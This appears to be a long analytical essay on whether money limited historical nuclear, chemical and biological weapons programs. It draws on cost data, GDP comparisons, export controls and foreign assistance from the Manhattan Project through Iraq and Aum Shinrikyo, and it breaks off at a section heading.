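# Was money the binding constraint in historical weapons programs?

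## What it means for money to be the binding constraint

The budget of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program is a poor guide to its results. Iraq spent billions of dollars on a nuclear program in the 1980s and had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended it. South Africa built six nuclear devices for a fraction of that sum. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese religious sect, paid for a chemical and a biological program from the same funds, and as far as anyone knows only the chemical one killed people.

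Political scientists, historians and intelligence analysts disagree about what held the failed programs back. The candidates are money, controlled materials, skilled people, competent management, sustained interest from political leaders, and time. The answer matters for arms control, since freezing a government's bank accounts does little to stop a program held back by bad management. It also matters for AI safety, where people ask what an AI system could do with money but few of the other inputs.

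Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "constraint". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal on intelligence, Dennis lists nine things a nation needs for nuclear weapons, apart from the will, and says the list is incomplete. Money is one of the nine, along with physicists, processing plants, enriched uranium or plutonium, and institutions that can run a large construction project. All nine are necessary, but the list doesn't show which of them any particular program was short of.

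### A toy program

The binding constraint is the input that would change the outcome if there were more of it and nothing else changed. An input is slack when there is already enough of it that adding more would change nothing.

Take an imaginary program that makes some product, it does not matter what. Each finished unit needs 20 million dollars, three trained teams who then stay with it, and one year in the only workshop. The inputs do not replace one another, so the scarcest sets the output:

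output = the smallest of (money ÷ 20 million), (teams ÷ 3) and (years)

Suppose a weapons program has 100 million dollars, six teams and eight years. It has enough money for five units and enough time for eight, but six teams can handle only two, so it makes two. Doubling the budget would not raise output, but adding three teams on the original budget would raise it to three. Teams are therefore the binding constraint, and money and time are slack.

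Conversion means turning money into another input, such as skilled people, materials or time. It may be impossible, and where it is possible it has a price. Suppose the program can now hire trained teams. If a team costs 10 million dollars, a third unit costs 50 million (20 million for the unit and 30 million for its teams), and money is the binding constraint. The original budget then buys three units and the doubled budget buys five. If a team costs 100 million, the third unit costs 320 million, and doubling the budget still adds no units.

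| Price of one more trained team | Budget of $100 million | Budget of $200 million | Budget of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for sale at any price | 2 units | 2 units | 2 units |
| $100 million | 2 units | 2 units | 3 units |
| $10 million | 3 units | 5 units | 8 units |

All three rows show the same program, starting with the same six teams. Whether money limits it depends on the cost of adding a team, which the budget alone doesn't show. In the bottom right cell the constraint shifts again, now to workshop time. Eight units cost 340 million dollars, and the last 60 million goes unspent because the workshop has no ninth year in which to build another.

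Economists who study growth use the same idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why reforms that work in one poor country fail in another. They measure how tightly an obstacle binds by the gain from easing it slightly (λ), which drops to zero when the obstacle stops binding. In one of their examples, abolishing very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if a country has enough savings but too few projects worth investing in. They also show that easing one obstacle while another remains severe can leave a country worse off. A weapons program might likewise suffer if a large budget increase started more projects than its managers could supervise.

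Real programs are less rigid than the toy example, which exaggerates to keep the logic clear. A laboratory that lacks experienced people can often get by with more attempts, more waste and more years, so an input is seldom perfectly slack. The useful question about a real program is usually how much difference extra money would have made, and the answer may be very little.

### Three questions about money

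There may be a minimum budget below which no program works. In the toy example it is 20 million dollars, the cost of the first unit. Money binds for a program with 15 million, which makes nothing, but the minimum has no effect on the result of a program with 100 million. So if every successful nuclear program had cost at least some given amount, a poor group could learn something about its prospects from that, but we would learn nothing about why a government that spent ten times as much failed to build a weapon. A cheap success, such as South Africa's, is evidence about the minimum, but it does not establish that a larger budget would have made no difference to South Africa.

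Whether more money would have helped a given program is a separate question, and a harder one to answer, because nobody can rerun the program with a bigger budget. The evidence is indirect. Work cancelled for lack of funds, or faster progress after a budget increase, suggests that money was the binding constraint, while unspent funds or equipment that nobody could operate suggest that it was not. An expensive failure like Iraq's also suggests that something other than money was the constraint, though a government can spend heavily overall and still underfund the one workshop that matters.

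The boldest claims are about conversion, meaning whether money can be turned into the other inputs a program needs. The novelist Tom Clancy once wrote that "a sufficiently wealthy individual" could produce an advanced nuclear weapon in five to ten years, on the ground that the science is public. The political scientist Graham Allison repeated this in a book on nuclear terrorism, and Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a study of why nuclear projects succeed or fail, quotes it as the extreme version of a common belief. Clancy's claim implies that money converts into every other input at a bearable price. Hymans thinks this is absurd, since whole states with reactors and trained physicists have tried for decades and failed. His objection is strong against Clancy's claim but weaker against the modest view that money converts into some inputs, in some countries, given time.

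Writers on biological weapons come close to the opposite extreme, where more money makes no difference. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that such programs rarely achieve what their sponsors expected, however much they invest. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that making a militarily useful weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Both claims are about weapons that would satisfy an army or cause mass casualties, which is a high bar, and neither implies that money bought nothing.

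Converting money into what a program needs also takes time, which a dollar price does not show. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. In the toy model, if a new team can only come from ten years of training and the program has eight years, no budget will produce the team in time. Hiring trained people would be quicker, but *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) found that successful nuclear states almost never did this for any significant part of their work. They educated their own scientists, sent some to train in foreign laboratories, often under the heading of nuclear energy, and brought them home. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell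 their services to hostile states, but no mass exodus occurred. The market for such teams seems to have been very thin, even for a rich buyer.

### Whether, when and how many

A weapons program's success can be judged by whether it obtained a weapon, when it did, or how many it obtained. The binding constraint may differ for each measure.

Hymans has the best-known figures on how often nuclear weapons projects succeed and how long they take. He counts 17 dedicated projects, meaning those in which a leadership had ordered a bomb rather than only exploratory research. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began from 1970 on, three had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average, and Iran's was still undecided. He warns that every such list is unreliable, because states hide their programs and scholars differ on what counts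 as one, but he adds that the other available lists show the same pattern. Knowledge of nuclear physics and general industrial skill both spread over those decades, so the slowdown is hard to explain if the inputs have simply become cheaper.

Delay can cause a program to fail. Iraq's project, by Hymans's dating, began in 1982 and ended after nine years. South Africa succeeded in five years and the United States in three. A program that lost a war in its ninth year, or was raided by police in its fifth, might have succeeded with another ten. Extra money would have mattered to such a program if it bought speed, even if it could not buy anything the program strictly lacked.

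Building several weapons is a different problem from building one. In 1945 the United States had shown that it could build a nuclear weapon, but according to Dennis, it could not have produced enough enriched uranium for a second uranium weapon before January 1946. The number of weapons it could build depended on how fast its plants made material. Allison argues that terrorist groups have an easier task than states because they want a single device and don't need a production line. If so, a budget far too small for an arsenal might be enough for one weapon, provided the group can obtain the material, which Allison's critics doubt.

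### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as text, drawings or data. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice and personal contact that written instructions do not fully convey. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) of things "that we know but cannot tell". His example was riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to explain how he kept his balance.

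*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (2000), describes a case from ordinary physics. A crystal's Q, or quality factor, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Western laboratories wanted such crystals for gravitational-wave detectors, but until the summer of 1999 none had measured more than about 50 million, although the Russians had published their method. Some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian result.

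In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still failed to get a high reading. He came back in 1999, and after another week the Glasgow apparatus passed 100 million. Most of what the group had learned was a matter of degree. The crystal hung in a loop of thread that needed a film of grease. The published account mentioned the grease, but there are no words for exactly how much to use. The visitor would run the thread across the bridge of his nose to grease it. The Glasgow physicists also learned patience, because he would go on adjusting for days where they would have accepted a low figure after a morning. Later that summer one of them repeated the measurement at Stanford without any of the Russians present.

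An earlier study by Collins was about a new type of laser. In a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021), he recalled that nobody who relied on the journal articles alone got one to work, although the articles were good.

More equipment would have done little for the Glasgow group during its years of failure. A few weeks with the right person helped a great deal and cost little more than travel. Tacit knowledge can therefore be cheap to acquire when the person who has it is willing to share it. But few people have weapons skills, governments watch those who do, and most people with these skills do not want to sell them.

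Tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates skills that go unspoken for shallow reasons, such as secrecy or not guessing what the other person needs to hear, from bodily skills like balance and from what people absorb only by living in a community. He thinks the first two can in principle become explicit, but that nobody can foresee how the third would. A machine can also replace a skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that anyone can buy. When that happens, money becomes the binding constraint where skill used to be. Skill can become the constraint again if it is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if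 weapons designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to do something close to inventing the weapons again.

How much a lack of tacit knowledge matters for a determined state is open to dispute. Dennis expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and longer delays, but not to stop a program outright. On that view, a program with enough money and time can overcome missing skill.

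### The hard step differs by weapon

Most analysts consider the hardest step in making nuclear weapons to be producing fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), which only states have managed. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected it to be the only hard step, but the design laboratory at Los Alamos needed several thousand staff for engineering work they had underestimated, according to an article in The Independent on MacKenzie and Spinardi's research. For biological weapons, the material is a smaller obstacle than the knowledge. Even a thorough grasp of civilian biology does not easily become expertise in weapons, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's research. Chemical weapons fall somewhere between the two. The underlying science is old, and the difficulty lies more in working safely at scale with hazardous substances,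 some of which are under international control. An amount of money that is ample for one kind of weapon may therefore make little difference for another, and a finding about nuclear programs cannot be applied to the other kinds without further argument.

### The programs in outline

The dates of the three nuclear programs below come from Hymans. The spending figures are commonly cited orders of magnitude, and they depend on what is counted, since a reactor or an enrichment plant may also serve a civilian purpose. Even the United States had never produced an official full account of what its nuclear weapons cost after more than 69 years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

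| Program | Dates | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear | 1942–1945 | Billions of dollars | Working weapons after three years |
| South Africa, nuclear | From 1974; dismantled in the early 1990s | Hundreds of millions | First success after five years; six devices in all |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1982–1991 | Billions | Abandoned after nine years without a weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | Early 1990s to 1995 | Tens of millions | Attacks in 1994 and 1995 that killed about twenty people |
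| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | About 1990 to 1995 | Millions | Attempted attacks with no known deaths |

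## The view that money and economic scale set the limit

The best evidence that money matters comes from the first program that succeeded, the Manhattan Project, which made the American atomic bombs of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of an audit of American nuclear spending, puts the cost through December 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. Of that, $20 billion was spent by August 1945, when the bombs were dropped on Japan. The whole war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 prices, so the bomb took roughly 0.6 percent of the total. Wellerstein's (2013) blog post *The price of the Manhattan Project* covers the same accounts, and the discussion under it arrives at $7 in every $1,000, or 0.7 percent, after rounding the project's cost up to $2 billion.

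The share was small because the American economy was so large. The United States spent more on small arms ($24 billion in 1996 prices) than on the bomb, and about three times as much on tanks ($64 billion). The B-29, the bomber that carried the weapons to Japan, also cost more, at about $3 billion in 1945 dollars, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a history for a veterans' group. A country with a much smaller economy would have had to give up a good part of its army to pay for the same program.

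### Several routes at once

Wellerstein estimates that about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that produced fissile material, and only 4 percent to the design laboratory at Los Alamos. The Brookings accounts break down as follows.

| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, uranium plant at Oak Ridge | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, uranium plant at Oak Ridge | $478 million | 25% |
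| S-50, uranium plant at Oak Ridge | $16 million | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge (headquarters, utilities, laboratories) | $183 million | 10% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Raw materials, research and overhead | $210 million | 11% |

The three uranium plants used three different methods, and Hanford made plutonium. The heavy water plants were only a backup, meant to supply a substitute for the graphite in the Hanford reactors if the graphite performed badly. The project never used heavy water on a large scale during the war.

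A simple example shows why a government in a hurry would pay for duplicates. Suppose a route to fissile material takes three, five or seven years, each equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which. One route takes five years on average and has a one in three chance of finishing in three. If a program pays for three such routes and uses whichever finishes first, the average falls to about 3.7 years and the chance of finishing in three years rises to 70 percent, but the program has paid for two plants it may not need. The returns fall off quickly, since another three routes would bring the average down only to about 3.2 years.

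The calculation assumes that the routes fail independently. If they all depend on the same bad managers or the same missing raw material, they fail together and the extra money achieves almost nothing. The Manhattan Project had some protection against this because different engineering problems delayed different plants.

With hindsight, the project could have cost much less. The Trinity test device and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium. The three uranium plants cost about $1 billion in total and by August 1945 had produced enough material for one weapon. Hanford, which made the plutonium, cost $390 million and had produced enough for at least two. But nobody could have known in 1942 that plutonium would be the cheaper route, and a government that backed only one route might have chosen the wrong one.

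In 1942 no one knew what the Manhattan Project would cost. Leslie Groves, the general who ran it, recalls in a memoir excerpt reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025) that the Army at first expected it to cost less than $100 million. Groves had been helping to run all Army construction, and his office spent more than that in a normal week. The final bill was about nineteen times as high, and the work went on. Few governments could have absorbed an overrun of that size. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, finds that the Allies had the same advantage in the war as a whole. He concludes that from 1942 they had a greater capacity than Germany and Japan for "taking risks, absorbing the cost of mistakes" and replacing losses, and that their larger economies decided the outcome.

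The strongest version of the money view is that wealth matters more for absorbing mistakes than for buying things. Every new weapons program involves expensive mistakes, and a rich sponsor can survive mistakes that would ruin a poor one.

### Steel, labor and industrial firms

The project got some of its resources through government allocation rather than simply by buying them. It took 0.6 percent of war spending, but Veterans Breakfast Club estimates that in 1943 it was using over half of all the Army's construction labor and steel. It directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak, and because turnover was high, some 500,000 Americans worked on it at one time or another. The government decided who got steel in the war economy, so a program with the same money but a lower priority would have had to wait.

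The project also relied on large existing firms. DuPont, the chemical company, designed and built several of the heavy water plants, and other contractors built the rest. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that he deplored the tendency of scientists to claim the achievement for themselves, because "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein agrees, and points out that nearly three quarters of the spending went to building plants and the rest to operating them. A reader commenting on his post adds that in 1941 the reserves of all the world's central banks could not have bought a gram of plutonium. Money could produce a bomb only through contractors, engineers and a construction industry, and the United States had more of these than any other country.

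Economic scale includes firms, engineers, power stations and steel mills as well as money, and a country that lacks these may not be able to buy them with $2 billion. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that economic scale sets the limit, but much weaker evidence that money alone does.

Germany complicates even the claim about scale. According to Harrison, the German and Soviet economies were about the same size in 1938, and by 1942, after the invasion had wrecked much of Soviet production, the German economy was substantially larger. Germany also had distinguished physicists, but Wellerstein judges that it was not close to a bomb, because it never turned its laboratory understanding into an industrial program. Defenders of the money view can answer that Germany had nothing to spare, since it was putting nearly all its military resources into the war in Russia. That is a fair reply, but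 it means that total output is a poor measure of what a government can spend on a bomb.

### A test on many countries

*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) describes the data behind a statistical study of whether economic scale matters in general, which a single case cannot show. Jo and Gartzke treat starting a weapons program and possessing a weapon as separate steps. They find that technological capability helps to explain which states start programs, while economic capability helps to explain which states come to possess weapons.

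Jo and Gartzke count a program as starting in the year when the highest decision maker authorizes it and ending when that person or a successor terminates it. For secret programs, they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. Their technology index covers 192 countries from the late 1930s to 2002, or 8,278 country-years (one country in one year). A state scores a point for each of seven things: uranium deposits, four kinds of specialist and two kinds of industrial output. The scores are yes-or-no because nobody knows how much of each input is enough. The measures are crude. For instance, a country that makes steel or aluminum counts as having metallurgists. The index has a correlation of 0.987 with an earlier one by Stephen Meyer, but the two use similar inputs, so the agreement shows consistency more than accuracy.

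Money is not among the seven components of the technology index, so the index does not simply measure wealth. The natural reading of the split between the two steps is that governments with engineers are tempted to begin a program and governments with large economies are able to finish one. In terms of the toy program in the previous section, skill would limit starting, and money or industry would limit finishing.

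Britain and the United States fit this view well. Jo and Gartzke date the start of Britain's program to October 1941, a few months before President Roosevelt authorized the American one. Britain had able physicists, and Churchill and the military chiefs had given the work priority, but it joined the Manhattan Project and did not test its own bomb until 1952. The United States, starting slightly later with a far larger economy, needed three years. Bombing, a labor shortage and the demands of the war also held Britain back, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the size of its economy.

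The general result calls for caution because the data cover many country-years but very few weapons states. Jo and Gartzke list 21 states that ever had a program. By their coding, nine came to possess weapons, ten had given up or lost their programs, and two (Iran and North Korea) still had active ones. North Korea tested a device in October 2006, one month after the date on the codebook. Any finding about which programs produce weapons therefore rests on about twenty cases.

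Five of the nine were also the great powers of the 1940s to 1960s: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Besides large economies, they had powerful enemies, and all five began their programs before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made such programs politically damaging. Researchers can try to adjust for these factors statistically, but with so few cases it is difficult to separate the effect of a large economy from that of being a great power.

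The date assigned to a country's first weapon also affects how important wealth appears. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke count it as possessing weapons only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. India waited out of political restraint, and in those years its economy grew from $500 billion to $979 billion, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre (GGDC). These and all later GDP figures are in 1990 dollars. A model that used the later date would associate the bomb with an economy almost twice as large as the one that built the device. When a growing country has a slow weapons program, the growth that happens in the meantime will generally look like a cause of the weapons.

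### GDP at the first bomb

A simpler test is to look at how large each country's economy was when it first had a bomb. Joshua Pollack, editor of the Nonproliferation Review, did this in *Bombs and Dollars* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) for the ten states that have tested a nuclear device or that scholars believe have built one. He used total GDP rather than GDP per person, reasoning that a government can draw on total output for one central project.

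Countries' GDPs when they built their first nuclear device ranged from $17 billion for Israel, which most scholars think had one by 1967, to $1,645 billion for the United States in 1945. North Korea had the second lowest, at $25 billion in 2006. The Soviet Union, India and China were all between $450 billion and $500 billion, and Pakistan and South Africa were well below that. Pollack concludes that resource levels "are not the key". He belongs to what he calls the demand school, which explains proliferation mainly by what governments want. He allows that a program needs some basic level of resources, and especially of managerial capacity, but thinks that most states of interest have enough.

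His figure for Pakistan looks wrong. He gives $139 billion for 1998, the year of its first tests, but the GGDC series has $259 billion for that year and $139 billion for 1985. He says the right year for Pakistan may be in the 1980s, so the figure may belong to an earlier year than the one he lists. Pakistan stays in the same place on the list either way.

Another objection is to the use of total GDP, because two countries with the same output do not have the same amount to spare if one has eight times as many people to feed. Pollack reports that Israel had fewer than 3 million people in 1967 and that North Korea had about 25 million in 2006. That makes output per person more than $5,500 in Israel and about $1,000 in North Korea. If each person needs $600 a year for bare necessities (an illustrative figure), Israel had about $15 billion left over and North Korea about $10 billion. For any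 figure above roughly $400, Israel had more left over for building a bomb. Harrison found something similar in the two world wars, where large but poor economies tended to disintegrate under attack because they had weak administration and farms that produced little surplus. The Soviet Union in 1941 was the great exception.

This changes the order at the bottom of the list more than it changes the argument. Israel's economy was still tiny in 1967. The Manhattan Project cost somewhat more, in 1990 dollars, than Israel's entire output that year, so Israel's program did not follow the American approach. Israel had foreign help and could use knowledge that had not existed in 1942. The Manhattan Project cost so much because the United States was first, finished in three years, and built several duplicate plants. Later programs did not need to spend as much.

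Pollack's list is therefore good evidence about the minimum scale. An economy of $17 billion was enough in at least one case, and many countries have larger ones. The list is much weaker evidence about whether scale improves the odds, because every state on it succeeded. It could look the same even if nine in ten large economies that tried had got the bomb and only one in ten small ones had.

### Adding the programs that failed

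The table below combines Pollack's ten states with six whose efforts ended without a weapon, since testing whether scale improves the odds requires including the failures. The GDP figures for those six come from GGDC and are for the year in which Jo and Gartzke date the end of the program, except for Iraq, where the figure is for 1990, the last year before the Gulf War. The Iranian entry is for the Shah's program, which the revolution disrupted; Jo and Gartzke date a second program from 1984.

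| State | Year | GDP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,645 | Bomb |
| Brazil | 1990 | 744 | No bomb |
| India | 1974 | 500 | Bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 466 | Bomb |
| China | 1964 | 450 | Bomb |
| Britain | 1952 | 358 | Bomb |
| France | 1960 | 345 | Bomb |
| Argentina | 1990 | 213 | No bomb |
| Iran | 1978 | 199 | No bomb |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 139 | Bomb |
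| South Africa | 1978 | 116 | Bomb |
| South Korea | 1975 | 112 | No bomb |
| Taiwan | 1976 | 75 | No bomb |
| Iraq | 1990 | 45 | No bomb |
| North Korea | 2006 | 25 | Bomb |
| Israel | 1967 | 17 | Bomb |

The two smallest economies succeeded and the second largest failed, but there is still a faint pattern in favor of scale. Of the 60 possible pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful state, the successful state had the larger economy in 37 (62 percent). If GDP made no difference, we would expect about 50 percent.

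Most of that small advantage comes from the early great powers. All six failures date from 1975 or later, so it is fairer to compare them with the four states that reached their first bomb after 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Pairing each of these states with each failure gives 24 comparisons, and the successful state had the larger economy in 11 of them, or 46 percent. Replacing Pollack's figure for Pakistan with the GGDC one for 1998 raises this to 54 percent. With so few cases, the difference between the two percentages is not meaningful, and the results suggest that GDP did not separate success from failure in the later period.

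The missing cases could shift this result somewhat. Libya gave up its program in 2003 but is not on Jo and Gartzke's list. *Total Purchasing Power Parity Converted GDP* (2012), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, puts Libya's 1990 output at about $32 billion, using a method similar but not identical to the others. Including Libya brings the later comparison to exactly 50 percent. The GGDC tables cover developing countries, so they lack five other states that ended their programs: Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania. Adding Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania, which had fairly small economies, would probably move the result back toward the money view, while adding Germany would move it away.

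GDP is also a poor measure of what governments spent on weapons programs. Iraq's economy was about half the size of South Africa's in 1982, the year Hymans gives for the start of the Iraqi project, and less than a third of its size by 1990, yet Iraq's program had a much larger budget. Testing whether money limited these programs would require annual budgets, and for most of the sixteen states nobody outside the government has reliable ones.

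The unit of measurement also distorts the comparison. Both series use international dollars, which adjust for the fact that a day's work or a bag of cement costs less in a poor country. This makes sense for a program that hires its builders at home, but it overstates the resources of one that has to import equipment and pay in foreign currency. The overstatement is especially large for India and China, where prices were low. A state that appears able to afford a bomb in international dollars may therefore have lacked the foreign currency to build one.

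Finally, a state listed as "no bomb" in the table may have stopped before it ran out of means. Taiwan dismantled its facilities under foreign pressure, South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the United States promised it protection, and Brazil and Argentina ended their work with a joint declaration in 1990. These governments might have finished if they had continued, so their cases are weak evidence about whether a larger economy would have helped. Iraq's program, which ended in a war, is closer to a test of capability, but there is no good reason to think the others would have had the same result.

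In their short notes on how each program ended, Jo and Gartzke mostly attribute the ending to political decisions, outside pressure, the fall of a government or defeat in war. The notes are meant only to justify dates, so they may omit cases where a shortage of funds contributed. The only budget cut they mention is in Argentina, where President Alfonsín, who took office after the military junta, cut the atomic energy commission's budget by 40 percent in 1984. This was a political choice to restrain the weapons work without ending it, and the program continued for another six years.

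## The view that controlled materials and foreign supply set the limit

After 1970, the size of a country's economy was a weak predictor of whether its nuclear weapons program succeeded. Around the same time, governments began to control trade in the materials and equipment needed for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. After India's test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment.

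The case for export controls rests on how hard fissile material is to obtain. The plants that make it need specialized equipment, which at first only a few countries could supply. If those countries refuse to sell, the argument goes, a program slows or stops whatever its budget. Defenders of this argument know that there are now more possible sellers. Braun and Chyba, who studied clandestine trade among newer nuclear states, argue that restricting the established suppliers is still necessary but no longer enough.

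Controls can work by raising the price of materials. The hypothetical program in the first section had 100 million dollars and six teams. Each unit cost 20 million dollars, but the program had only enough teams to complete two. If controls raise the cost of a unit to 50 million, it can still complete two. Above 50 million, it can complete at most one, and money replaces teams as the binding constraint. A program that can neither buy nor make the material produces nothing, whatever its budget. Much of the dispute is about which of these situations real controls create.

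### Counting car factories

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates at least 40 countries knew enough to produce nuclear weapons if they had the fissile material. Sagan (2010) reports in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that many who repeated this left out the condition about fissile material. Greenpeace, for example, said 35 to 40 countries could build a weapon within months.

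Sagan, a political scientist, thinks his own field made much the same mistake in its data. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study listed ten things a country needed to build nuclear weapons and used indirect measures for those that are hard to observe. A country that had run a research reactor for three years was assumed to have nuclear engineers, and one that made cars and either radios or televisions was assumed to have specialists in explosives and electronics. By this measure, 34 states could have built nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll's update, which assumed that every state could get uranium on the open market, found 48 for 1992. Hymans took Stoll's figures as evidence that many states could build a bomb but few wanted one, and concluded in an early book that supply controls were losing their value.

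The seven-part index that Jo and Gartzke built from similar components also gives strange results. For 2001 it ranks Trinidad and Tobago as closer to a nuclear weapon than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first test. It ranks Egypt, which had two research reactors, above South Africa, which had built six devices and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Sagan proposes looking instead at which fuel-cycle facilities a country has, meaning plants that enrich uranium, reactors that yield plutonium and plants that separate it.

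His criticism weakens the finding that technological capability explains which states start programs, since that finding rests on the index. But his alternative won't explain why some governments managed to build enrichment plants and others did not. The plants will predict weapons well because some governments build them to get a bomb.

Sagan also reviews estimates of how long it takes to build a bomb. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated one year for a country that already had fissile material, four for one that had only a reactor, and at least six for one starting from nothing. By those figures, getting the material accounts for most of the time. A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues broke a first program into 196 tasks and estimated that it would take six and a half years at a normal pace and just under five in a crash effort, so urgency and extra spending together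 would save about a year and a half.

Both studies drew on American experience and assumed a competent organization, which Sagan considers optimistic for most newcomers. The third study, by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2005), used the historical record. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuges, the machines most often used to enrich uranium, seven had produced more than gram quantities of material, and reaching significant production took 14 years on average. Sagan also distrusts these averages, because they mix rich and poor countries and don't account for the tightening of export controls over the period.

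Tighter controls could explain part of the slowdown that Hymans found in projects begun from 1970 on. But most of the states that started these later projects were also poorer and had less experience with large projects, so the averages cannot separate the two causes.

### Help from abroad

If foreign supply sets the limit, states that receive help should succeed more often than those that do not. Kroenig (2009) tested this in *Importing the Bomb* with a list of twelve states that received what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. This assistance could be help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could produce such material.

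| Recipient | First help | Supplier | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | None |
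| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | 2006 |

Three of the twelve had nuclear weapons by 2000, when his data end. Six other states got them without help of this kind.

Kroenig estimated that sensitive nuclear help multiplied a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by about eight, after adjusting for income, industry, rivalries and alliances. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, so the estimate for only the 18 states that had a weapons program is more useful. Among those states, the factor was about 4.4, and its standard error implies a 95 percent range from roughly 1.1 to 17. Help probably mattered, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

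Kroenig also reports that the result holds when he removes any one of China, Israel and Pakistan, but loses statistical significance when he removes any two. When he matched recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, the estimated effect grew to about thirteenfold. But he matched on measures such as income and alliances, which could not capture how badly a government wanted the bomb, and governments that want one badly are also the most likely to ask for help. Industry had an even larger effect than foreign help. States with their own steel production and more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity ran about 31 times the risk of states without them, which also supports the argument from economic scale.

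For most of the period, a government's access to sensitive nuclear help depended more on its relations with possible suppliers than on its budget. Kroenig found that suppliers often charged little or nothing, because they wanted the recipient to be stronger. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s, and both refused. According to Kroenig's table, France agreed to help Egypt in 1980, but he still describes Egypt's program as rudimentary.

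In the successful cases, foreign suppliers provided training as well as equipment. France built Israel's reactor and reprocessing plant, trained Israeli scientists in French facilities and let Israeli observers attend French weapons tests. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant there was fully working.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially when they faced a security threat. He argues that civilian projects leave behind trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy that a weapons program can use. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he found no significant support for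 the idea that oil producers were more likely to receive civilian help.

In his own check, however, Kroenig found that countries that had received help building a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, perhaps because they had accepted the treaty's bargain of civilian technology in return for restraint. *Supply to Deny* likewise argues that nuclear assistance has helped limit proliferation. The two sides measure civilian help differently, and the question is still open.

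Hymans, writing in Security Studies, doubts that civilian cooperation builds weapons capacity at all. He argues that it often hampers developing countries by strengthening scientists' position at home and making it easier for them to emigrate. The successful states in Carrigan's study also sent people abroad, but those people returned.

### "Stop Helping Me"

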